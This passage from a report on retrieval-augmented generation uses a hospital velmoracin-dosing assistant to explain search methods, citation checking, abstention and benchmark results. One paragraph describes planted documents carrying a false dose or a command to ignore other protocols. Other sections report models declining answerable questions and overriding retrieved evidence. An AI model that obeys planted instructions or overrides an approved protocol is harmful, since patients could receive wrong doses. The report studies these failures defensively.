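- **Passage B:** "Velmoracin: in patients with weak veins, inject slowly."

If 12 passages contain "velmoracin" and 20 contain "weak", the words' IDFs are 4.4 and 3.9. Each matching word adds its IDF to a passage's score, assuming both passages are about average length. Passage A scores 4.4 because it shares only the drug's name with the question. Passage B contains both words and scores 8.3, so a system that passed on only the top result would give the model passage B's advice about veins.

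Embedding search handles this better. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The system computes the vectors of all passages in advance. When a question arrives, it computes the question's vector and looks for the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

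cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

With two numbers per vector instead of hundreds, the question might be (3, 1), passage A (2, 1) and passage B (1, 3). The question's similarity is 0.99 to A and 0.60 to B. Passage A ranks first although it contains neither "weak" nor "kidneys", because texts about kidneys and texts about creatinine clearance resemble each other.

The same tolerance is dangerous with names. Suppose the hospital also stocks a sedative called velmoradin. An embedding model that has rarely or never seen either drug's name may give the two names nearly the same vector, so a question about one drug could retrieve the dose of the other. BM25 treats the names as different words, and it is also reliable for order codes and protocol numbers.

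Research results also depend on the material. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained embedding search with BM25, the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. BM25 did slightly better on a set of claims to verify, most of which were about named people and things. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for BRIGHT, a benchmark of hard questions from online forums. The best embedding model put a relevant document first for 27.8% of the questions and BM25 for 11.4%, but BM25 did better on questions about Pony, a little-used programming language, with 5.4% against 1.3%.

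*Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey, favours combining embedding search and keyword search for robustness. A common method ignores their scores, which are on different scales, and adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each passage across the two lists. If passage A comes first by embedding and fifth by keyword, it gets 1/61 + 1/65, or 0.0318. If passage B comes ninth by embedding and first by keyword, it gets 0.0309, so A ranks higher.

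### Rewriting the question and reranking the results

Neither index works well for the question "vel max dose crcl 24??" because the protocol doesn't contain "vel" or "crcl". The system may need to rewrite the question before it searches. With a list of the pharmacy's abbreviations, it could expand this one to "velmoracin maximum dose creatinine clearance 24".

HyDE has a language model write a hypothetical answer and uses it as the search query, because an answer tends to resemble the relevant passage more than the question does. Tang and colleagues warn that the search will look for text similar to the invented answer, whether or not the documents support that answer. If the hypothetical answer says 1,000 mg, it will resemble the 2023 protocol more closely than the current one.

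*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of applying HyDE to every question, using a score from 0 to 100 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The score rose from 66.2 to 81.1 when the inputs were claims to verify, hardly changed on general questions, and fell by two or three points on questions about finance and English grammar. Rewriting evidently helps most when the input doesn't look like a question.

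Reranking comes after the search. An embedding model computes a passage's vector before anyone asks a question, whereas a reranker reads the question and passage together and scores how well they fit. This is more accurate but slower, so a system usually reranks only the first 20 to 100 results. In Ferrazzi and colleagues' tests, reranking the top 20 raised the average score from 45.5 to 48.0, or to 49.5 when combined with rewriting. A very small collection doesn't need the first search. The application in *Derivation Prompting* (2026) had fewer than a hundred passages, so its developers could rerank all of them, which consistently beat using embeddings.

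A reranker can't replace the date filter, because it scores documents by relevance, and the 2023 dosing table is just as relevant to the pharmacist's question as the 2026 one.

### From passages to an answer

The next choice is how many passages to put in the prompt. One may be enough for a single fact, but many questions need several. Banerjee and colleagues tested search on 609 news articles, using questions that each needed two to four facts. The first ten passages included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. The pharmacist's question may also need two passages, one with the table of limits and one with the hospital's rule on which body weight to use in the Cockcroft–Gault formula. A test that counts the search as successful when it finds either passage would not show when the other is missing.

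Adding passages makes the prompt more likely to contain everything needed for the answer, but it also adds distracting text. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) describes a system that gives the model small portions of the retrieved text one after another. The system did as well as or better than giving the model all the text at once, and it used less than half as many tokens on average.

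The prompt should make citations easy to check. Banerjee and colleagues number every line of the supplied text and ask the model for an answer and the numbers of all the lines it is based on, or "NA" if the text doesn't contain the answer. Software can then confirm that the cited lines exist and show them beside the reply. On one difficult test with very long prompts, asking for line numbers also raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points, but one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not benefit.

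Models often cite only part of what an answer depends on. When the answer depended on two planted facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 65% of the time and the second 21% of the time. A dosing assistant, for example, should therefore have separate fields for the source of the dose limit and the source of the creatinine value, and software should reject any reply that leaves either field empty.

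The assistant also has to abstain when no passage answers the question, but embedding search always returns the nearest passages, even if the collection has nothing on the drug. The developer can use the test questions that have no answer to set a minimum score for passages, or let the model decide when to abstain. Lewis and colleagues saw it as an advantage that their system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. For a pharmacist this would be a drawback, because the system is supposed to answer from the protocol, not from parametric knowledge.

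Newer models tend to err by declining to answer too often. *MC-Search* (2026) found that strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro often declined when they had only one retrieved item. In Banerjee and colleagues' test on research papers, models declined 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when working from retrieved passages, and 13% to 18% when they had the full papers. An abstention may therefore mean that the search failed, so the system should reply "I could not find a current limit" and never "there is no limit".

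### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues did not put all the passages into one prompt. Their system computed an answer's probability separately for each passage and then took a weighted sum:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z one of the top few passages, typically five or ten. The first factor is the weight the search gives to the passage, which grows exponentially with the match between its vector and the question's. The second factor is the probability that the language model generates the answer when given that passage.

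Suppose the search gives a weight of 0.7 to the 2026 table and 0.3 to the 2023 table, and the model copies the figure in front of it 95% of the time and the other figure 5% of the time. The probability of "500 mg" is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

and "1,000 mg" gets the remaining 0.32. The weights depend on how well each passage matches the question, so an old table that matched slightly better would win. A second version of the formula takes the sum separately for each token, which lets one sentence draw on several passages.

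Lewis and colleagues jointly trained the language model and the search system's question encoder, using only questions and their answers. If a passage made the right answer more probable, training increased that passage's weight for similar questions. The system, whose language model had 400 million parameters, answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters.

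Most current systems use neither the sum nor the joint training. The developer puts all the passages into one prompt, and a general model reads them together without any change to its weights. This works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain, and it lets the model combine facts from different passages or compare the dates on two versions of a document. But the search no longer learns from right and wrong answers, so somebody has to tune it by hand against a test. The system also no longer calculates how much each passage contributed to the answer, which is one reason to ask for citations.

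### One search, several searches or the whole document

The steps so far run the same way for every question. In agentic retrieval, the model generates the search queries itself and may search again depending on the results.

Suresh and colleagues, at Microsoft, gave models four tools: one to search the whole collection, one to find words within a document, one to open a document at a chosen line, and one to summarise the work so far when the prompt gets too long. On BRIGHT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with these tools ranked a relevant document first for 49.6% of questions, against 8.4% for a single search. It used 2.6 times as many tokens. On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings averaging 116,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini with the tools answered 92% of questions correctly. A traditional retrieval system answered 24% correctly, and GPT-5-mini scored 94% when given the right page.

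The sixfold gain on BRIGHT exaggerates the advantage because the baseline is weak. The baseline is a single search with Microsoft's search engine, which was built for speed and scale and did worse than plain BM25. The gain over the best embedding model, which scored 27.8%, is less than twofold but still large.

Ferrazzi and colleagues found much smaller differences. Their agent was better than the fixed pipeline at rewriting questions, averaging 55.6 against 52.8, but it scored 43.9 at choosing the best passages, below both the pipeline with a reranker (49.5) and a plain search. It searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half of the documents it then retrieved were ones it already had. It also used 3.3 times as many input tokens. Much of the disagreement is probably because their agent could only repeat the search, whereas Microsoft's could open a document and read on. Reading on helps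 with long filings, where the first search often finds the right document but the wrong page.

The third option is to give the model whole documents instead of passages. In the research-paper test, Banerjee and colleagues gave five models either all eleven papers or the passages that a search found in them. Every model scored higher with the full papers, by 0.05 to 0.13. The gaps were larger in the same study's test on news articles, such as 86% against 60% for GPT-5, but there the long prompt always contained the right articles, while the search had to find them among 609. Both tests used plain embedding search, so a better retrieval pipeline might have narrowed the gap.

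*Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier benchmarks, long prompts do better on comparisons and complex reasoning, while retrieval does better at looking up facts and at abstaining. Models can also overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. Long prompts also cost more. For Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the paper puts the cost of a 100,000-token prompt at $0.028, about 37 times the $0.00076 for an attempt with retrieved passages, which uses about 2,600 tokens.

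A combination makes sense for the pharmacy. A fixed search with a date filter can identify the velmoracin protocol, and the system can then put the whole document in the prompt if it is only a few pages long. This preserves footnotes and exceptions that a single passage might omit. For questions that compare several drugs, the system could use model-directed search with a cap on the number of rounds.

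### How much retrieval helps on its own

Many comparisons of systems with and without retrieval also change the model or the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is more useful, because OpenAI ran the same models on the same prompts with web browsing on and off. The prompts asked for long answers about concepts, about particular people, places and other objects, and for biographies. OpenAI's o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them on the web. These are the percentages of false claims:

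| Prompts | GPT-5-thinking, browsing off | GPT-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Objects | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Biographies | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the false claims in biographies but only about a quarter to a third of those about concepts, as expected if parametric knowledge is weakest on facts that few texts repeat. GPT-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three sets. A better model can therefore improve accuracy more than a search tool can for public facts, though not for private information such as a hospital's protocol.

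People often quote a much larger difference from the same document, in which GPT-5 hallucinates 9.6% of the time with browsing and 47% without, but these figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of browsing. The 9.6% is the share of claims that OpenAI found to be wrong when gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, answered ordinary ChatGPT prompts. The 47% is the share of questions that the same model got wrong on SimpleQA, a set of short and deliberately difficult questions.

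GPT-5-thinking allows a fairer comparison on SimpleQA. OpenAI reported 55% correct without web access, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites 95.1% with it. But SimpleQA's questions are short and have one undisputed answer, which makes them the easiest kind to answer with a search engine.

Fan and colleagues built a harder test, with conversations of three questions each in which the model had to cite a source for its claims. A judge model looked up the sources. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it, and in coding a whole reply counted if it used an invented package or function. These are the percentages:

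| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |

A true claim with a wrong reference counts as a hallucination, so the answers without search were probably more accurate than the figures indicate, and part of the improvement with search is better citation rather than better facts. Search roughly halved the average hallucination rate for Opus but did not reduce GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases. Newer models have replaced both, but this uneven effect is one more reason for the hospital to rely on its own test.

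Even with search, 29% of Opus's claims about medical guidelines failed the check. In most of the remaining failures on research questions, the model cited a real source that did not support the claim. Fan and colleagues note that the models often couldn't open PDF files. A hospital that supplies clean text of its own protocols avoids the PDF problem, but other errors still occur with retrieval.

### What retrieval adds that training does not

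Lewis and colleagues showed that changing the documents can change a model's answers without retraining it. They listed 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model who held each, once with Wikipedia from 2016 and once with Wikipedia from 2018. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 documents and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 documents. When the documents came from the other year, accuracy was 12% or lower. If the hospital lowers the velmoracin ceiling, it can replace the protocol's passages in the index the same day.

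The hospital can also control which documents each user sees. Software can check a user's permissions before the search, so that a ward nurse's question never retrieves documents reserved for a clinical trial team. The system Suresh and colleagues describe keeps the access rules of the company's existing search engine. Training a model on the documents doesn't allow this control, because the model's weights don't keep one document's contents separate from another's, and anyone who can question the model might draw out what it learned.

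People can also read the stored text, which they can't do with a model's weights. An auditor can list every document the assistant can use. If the system also records which passages it put in each prompt, someone investigating a wrong dose can see exactly what the model was given.

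## Finding out why a retrieval system gave a wrong answer

Suppose the pharmacist asks about velmoracin and the assistant answers 1,000 mg, twice the current maximum. The search may have missed the 2026 protocol, or the model may have had the right table and taken the figure from somewhere else. Both failures can produce the same answer but need different fixes, so the hospital has to check its record of what the search returned and what went into the prompt.

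| What went wrong | Symptom | Check | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the passage | The assistant abstains, or answers from a loosely related source | Look for the right passage in the recorded search results | Change how the system splits documents, rewrites questions or ranks results |
| The model used a similar passage | The figure is real but belongs to another year, drug or patient group | Ask again with only the right passage in the prompt | Filter by date and drug before the search, and label every passage |
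| The passages did not contain the answer | The answer is plausible, but no passage supports it | Ask whether a person could answer from the passages alone | Add the missing document, or have the assistant abstain |
| The model overrode the passage | The answer contradicts the passage in the prompt | Change the figure in a test copy and see whether the answer follows | Tell the model to use only the passages, or try another model |
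| The source was wrong, outdated or planted | The answer matches its source and is still false | Compare the source with the approved version | Remove the source, and limit who can add documents |
| The citation does not support the sentence | The reader opens the source and cannot find the claim | Compare each sentence with the lines it cites | Require line numbers, and reject sentences that fail the comparison |

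A quick way to narrow down the cause is to ask the same question without documents, then with the right document alone, then through the full system. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) compares models in this way on documents that change over time. One question asked which customs code had replaced 3204.13.00 in a 2015 update. The model Kimi answered correctly when it had the order that made the change. In the full system, it replied that it saw no entry for the code, because the search had returned neighbouring orders instead.

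Another question asked when a set of rules came into force. Gemini correctly answered 5 June 2016 without any documents. When given the official notification, it misread a date in the Bangla calendar and answered 2 June, an error that better search would not have prevented.

### How much each repair would gain

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of the test questions. The assistant answers 95% of these correctly, and 20% of the others, through general knowledge or luck. Its overall accuracy is

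0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875

or 87.5%. The hospital can measure all three figures with the test it already has, because the pharmacists recorded the document and table row behind each answer. They should list every place where the fact appears. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) argues that scoring against a single correct passage breaks down in long documents that repeat their facts. If the velmoracin ceiling also appears in an appendix, a search that finds the appendix has succeeded.

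In 1,000 questions, the assistant makes 125 errors. It makes 45 of them with the right passage in the prompt and 80 without it, so almost two thirds of the errors come from the tenth of questions on which the search failed. Here is what some improvements would gain:

| Change | Overall accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds 95% of passages instead of 90% | 91.25% | 3.75 |
| The search finds every passage | 95% | 7.5 |
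| The model answers 97.5% correctly with the passage instead of 95% | 89.75% | 2.25 |
| The model always answers correctly with the passage | 92% | 4.5 |
| The model answers 40% correctly without the passage instead of 20% | 89.5% | 2 |

Raising the model's accuracy when it has the passage by one percentage point adds 0.9 of a point to overall accuracy, while raising search success by one point adds 0.75. Search still offers the larger total gain because it has more room to improve. That gain may be somewhat smaller in practice, since the passages that are hardest to find may also be the hardest to read.

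The most valuable repair may be to have the assistant abstain whenever the search fails, but its value can't be seen from accuracy alone. The assistant would lose its 20 lucky answers, and accuracy would fall to 85.5%, but errors would drop from 125 to 45. With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, the score for the 1,000 questions would rise from −250 to 450.

### Missed passages and similar ones

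Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how often search is at fault in commercial products. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, they generated multiple-choice questions from new BBC stories in six languages, and they tested six chatbots with web search on the resulting 2,100 questions. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, while GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. On the English questions, models scored 51% to 61% without search and 89% to 97% with it.

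Choosing from five answer options is easier than writing an answer. When the researchers had the chatbots write their own answers to one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. BBC stories are also easier to find in a web search than most documents.

Three judge models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
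| The search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The reply had a format that software could not score | 9.2% |
| The model overrode what it had found | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 3.3% |

Search failures account for 71.5% of the errors. The figures for the smaller categories are rough, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the cases. The model also contributes to some of the search failures, because it chooses the search terms and selects which results to use.

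Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% against 89% to 91% in the other languages. One Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English sources gave 10% to 12%, and models that found those sources repeated their figure. The researchers sent all their queries from the United States, which may have made English results more likely, and the Hindi stories included more local news. Still, a pharmacy assistant could easily make the same kind of error by finding a general maximum for velmoracin in a national reference and faithfully reporting that instead of the hospital's own limit.

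Similar names can mislead a search too. Magesh and colleagues describe a request to Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge.

Even when the search succeeds, similar documents can mislead the model. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports an experiment by Ben Faircloth of the AI company Seekr that separates the two problems. Faircloth asked two open models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which look much alike from year to year. These are the percentages of correct answers:

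| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right statement | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| The right statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Results of a search across all statements, counting only questions it answered | 37.1 | 30.4 |

With the similar statements added, Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly and Qwen four fewer. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few questions, but the right statement was in the prompt each time, so the search can't have caused the drop.

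The much larger drop in the last row came mostly from the search selecting the wrong record. If Llama still answered 85% of questions correctly when it had the right statement, and none correctly without it, then the search supplied that statement for roughly 0.371/0.85, or about 44%, of the questions Llama answered. The same calculation for Qwen gives 35%. The true figures would be lower if the models guessed some answers correctly without the right statement. Both models date from 2024, and a newer one would probably confuse the years less often, but it would have the same trouble when the search didn't return the right statement.

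Financial reports are particularly hard to search passage by passage. According to *Beyond Top-K* (2026), they contain thousands of nearly identical numbers, and the header that gives a figure's year and units may be some distance above it. As with dosing tables, a passage from the middle of a table can contain the right number without the header that identifies it.

If old versions have to stay searchable, a date filter can't be used to remove them, so the prompt should specify which version to use. The instructions in *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned Treasury records, require the latest revision of a figure unless the question names a date or document. They also include the sentence "Do not rely on the first matching value you encounter."

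### When the passages do not contain the answer

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. The 2026 dosing table is relevant to the pharmacist's question, but nobody could answer from it without knowing the patient's creatinine clearance. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for this, in which a question has sufficient context if someone could give a plausible answer from the passages. Contradictory passages fail the test unless they also contain a way to choose between them.

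The test needs only the question and the passages, so it can run on live questions that nobody has written an answer for. It checks whether the passages are complete enough to give an answer, not whether they are true, so the patient's record and the 2023 protocol together count as sufficient context for the answer "1,000 mg". Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the definition and one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases.

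Joren and colleagues used such labels to sort models' answers to general questions. When the context was insufficient, the best models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, sometimes they filled in a missing step in the reasoning, and sometimes they guessed right on a yes-or-no question.

They also found that models abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop is expected, because retrieval supplies information the models need to answer, but they still often answered wrongly when the passages didn't contain enough information. Both models date from 2024. In Banerjee and colleagues' more recent tests, models often declined questions they could have answered.

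The obvious fix is to block every answer that fails the sufficiency test. Suppose the test is right 93% of the time, both when the passage is there and when it is missing. In the 1,000-question example, it would block 93 of the 100 questions without the passage, and also 63 of the 900 with it. Errors would fall from 125 to about 47, and correct answers from 875 to about 797. The hospital would lose about one correct answer for each error it prevented. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses 9 points, but makes almost no difference if it loses 1.

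Joren and colleagues' more selective method combines the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, and abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a chosen level. For some models, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. On one set of questions where a small model did badly, adding the sufficiency label did not improve the results.

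Blocking an answer prevents harm but doesn't help the pharmacist, so someone should review the blocked questions. If the collection has the missing passage, the search needs to be improved. If it doesn't, the hospital needs to add a document, or perhaps supply a value from the patient's record.

### When the model and the passage disagree

In the BBC test, overriding the evidence caused between 6% and 10% of most chatbots' errors, but 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro was still among the most accurate, so its own judgement probably helped on other questions. In one case, an article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, which is about 4,023 km, and a model changed it to the standard figure of 4,096 km. The standard figure may well be closer to the truth than the article's round number.

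A hospital can't allow its assistant the same freedom. If the model learned in pretraining that the usual maximum is 1,000 mg, it may replace the protocol's 500 mg with that figure. To check for this, a tester can change 500 to 450 in a copy of the passage and repeat the question several times. If the answer changes to 450, the model is taking the figure from the passage. If it stays at 500 or becomes 1,000, the figure comes from somewhere else.

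Models can also trust a search too much. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, tested this with 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Six researchers spent eight months on the questions and revised each one until several models repeatedly failed it. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
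| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 63.8 |

Search halved the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. With search, the model gained about 5 points on questions about 2025, whose answers it could not have learned in training, but lost about 21 on questions about the years before 2024. On the older questions, bad search results evidently displaced correct knowledge.

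The OpenAI models used ChatGPT's built-in search, while the researchers pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. Pasted results slightly lowered GPT-4.1's score but built-in search raised it, so a developer who only adds search results to a prompt may see less benefit than the GPT-5 figures suggest.

Retrieving the right page would not have prevented every wrong answer. With only a helpful document in the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 49.2%. Irrelevant documents lowered accuracy, especially for small models. GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% correctly when the helpful document came first among 12 misleading ones, and 3.9% when there were 30. The questions are also hard for people. Five researchers who tried 50 of them, using Google and allowed 15 minutes per question, averaged 38.8%.

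How much a model should trust retrieved text depends on where the text comes from. On the open web, the model needs to weigh sources and sometimes reject what it finds. For a dose limit in a hospital's approved protocol, it should report the protocol's figure and flag it if it looks wrong, but not substitute another.

### Wrong, outdated and planted sources

If the source is wrong, a model that reads it perfectly will still give a wrong answer. Outdated sources are a problem in law, as they are in pharmacy, because legal databases keep the text of decisions that courts have since overruled. Magesh and colleagues preregistered 202 legal questions and ran them on three commercial research tools in the spring of 2024. All three tools used retrieval, which some of their vendors had advertised as a way to avoid or eliminate hallucinations.

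The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or left out citations for key claims. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
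| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a complete answer, so its hallucination rate, which was similar to that of Lexis+ AI, makes it look safer than it was. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

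In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching vehicles as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. The search had found the right document, but the model misread its effect on the rule. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that its software added citations after the model had written the text and left out those to overruled cases. Such a filter would leave the outdated rule in the answer but remove the citation that could alert a reader to the problem.

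LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and no later study has repeated the test on the same products. The closest is a Vals AI report from October 2025, which tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the report concluded that both specialised and general tools can now match or exceed lawyers' accuracy in legal research. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing. The report is evidence that legal research tools can be good, but it doesn't show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved.

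Research databases have a similar problem with retracted papers, which their tools can handle inconsistently. Tay reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that the assistant on the research site scite.ai readily used one paper flagged as retracted but would not bring up another retracted paper, even when the search was narrowed to its title and year. Users can't tell from an ordinary answer which behaviour to expect.

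Some false sources are created deliberately, like the fabricated Wedgewood polls that reached AI answers before the midterms. In a hospital, anyone who can add a file to the collection could plant a false dose, or a command to the model such as an instruction to ignore all other protocols. The hospital should record who added each document and regularly compare the collection with its list of approved versions. Limiting who can add files is more dependable than relying on the model to recognise a trick.

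The false information may also come from the person asking. Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in some of their English questions and let the chatbots answer that there was too little information. For example, one question attributed a figure to the Heritage Foundation that the article had credited to another organisation. Four models that scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false detail 64% of the time.

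Models sometimes noticed the false detail and still answered incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted it in 78% of cases but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 spotted it in 59% and answered 70% correctly. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because each model was given only 100 questions, all designed to mislead. But a pharmacist could well ask, "Since the maximum is 1,000 mg, can she take it in two doses?" The test should include questions like this, and a reply should pass only if it corrects the limit.

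### Citations that do not support the sentence

HalluHard, the citation test by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions, and a language model writes two follow-ups to each. Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at a rate of 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it, the best result in the study. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with search.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated two kinds of failure. These are the percentages of claims affected, and one claim can have both:

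| System | The cited source does not exist or its details are wrong | The source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |

Search removed most of the false references, so the remaining failures were mainly of the second kind. One answer correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the benchmark's questions as time-sensitive, although they must have answers that don't change over time. Checking that links open would catch very few of these errors.

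The judge model and two human annotators checked whether the source supported each of more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with the annotators 87.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Small differences between systems could therefore be due to judge errors, but the gap between the two columns is far too large to come from them.

Mistakes can also carry over within a conversation. Outside coding, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared. An assistant should search again for each follow-up about a dose and never treat its own earlier reply as a source.

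It's important to read the cited sources, because a model that cites sources more often isn't necessarily more accurate. In the BBC test, GPT-5 gave a source in 97.8% of its replies but ranked fifth of six in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro ranked third, although it gave sources least often, in 84.7% of its replies. A model can also give a correct answer but cite the wrong source. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes CiteVQA, a test of questions about PDFs that gives credit for a right answer only if the model also points to the right place in the document.

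Software can do part of the checking if it searches a small enough part of the source. Tesseract Academy's *Open research, July 2026* (2026) tested whether searching the source for the stated figure would catch errors in answers about financial filings. Searching only the cited page caught 57.4% of the errors, while searching the whole filing caught 3.6%. A typical filing contained 1,270 different numbers, against 69 on the cited page, so a wrong figure usually appeared somewhere in the filing by coincidence. Likewise, "1,000 mg" probably appears in the 2026 protocol as the limit for some other drug, so the software should search only the cited row.

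Calculated figures need a separate check because they may not appear in any source. Tesseract Academy tried accepting a figure missing from the sources if arithmetic could produce it from the cited numbers. Under this rule, 629 of 638 answers passed, and 45.8% of those were wrong, because arithmetic can produce almost any result when there are enough numbers to combine. The assistant should instead state which values and formula it used, so that software can repeat that one calculation.

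### What newer models have improved

Newer models are better at searching and at handling bad results. On the SealQA questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 32.7% with search in early 2025, and GPT-5 later scored 63.8%. Pham and colleagues caution that they published the questions before testing GPT-5, so they may have been in its training data or it may have found them online. Suzgun and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on current news, in which the best systems answered about 60% of questions correctly in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024. Their own best result of 95.6% comes from different questions, but the improvement is too large for that to explain.

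Pham and colleagues found that recent models no longer overlook a document just because it is in the middle of a long prompt, although their scores still drop when the prompt contains many misleading documents.

Longer reasoning helps less consistently. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of the time with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting. Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about invented artworks and papers, which models often declined to answer. The models were more likely to guess about real but obscure works, perhaps because they had learned just enough to produce something plausible. The results for obscure works are more relevant to a hospital, because its drugs are mostly real and sometimes obscure.

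The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies and probably read documents more accurately. Suppose a better model in the worked example raised accuracy from 95% to 99% when the search found the right passage, and nothing else changed. Overall accuracy would reach 91.1%, and about 90% of errors would come from questions where the search had failed.

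## Using tools for calculations, records and live data

Even a perfect search of the hospital's documents cannot fully answer the pharmacist's question, because the dose also depends on the patient's creatinine clearance. Copying the laboratory records into the document index would not help for long, since a copy made last night would not include this morning's result. The assistant can instead use one tool to look up the patient's latest creatinine value and another to calculate the clearance.

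### How a tool call works

A tool is an ordinary program with a description that a language model can read. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) writes it as

t = {n, d, p, e}

where n is the name, d the description, p the parameters and e the code that runs. A tool call goes through six steps:

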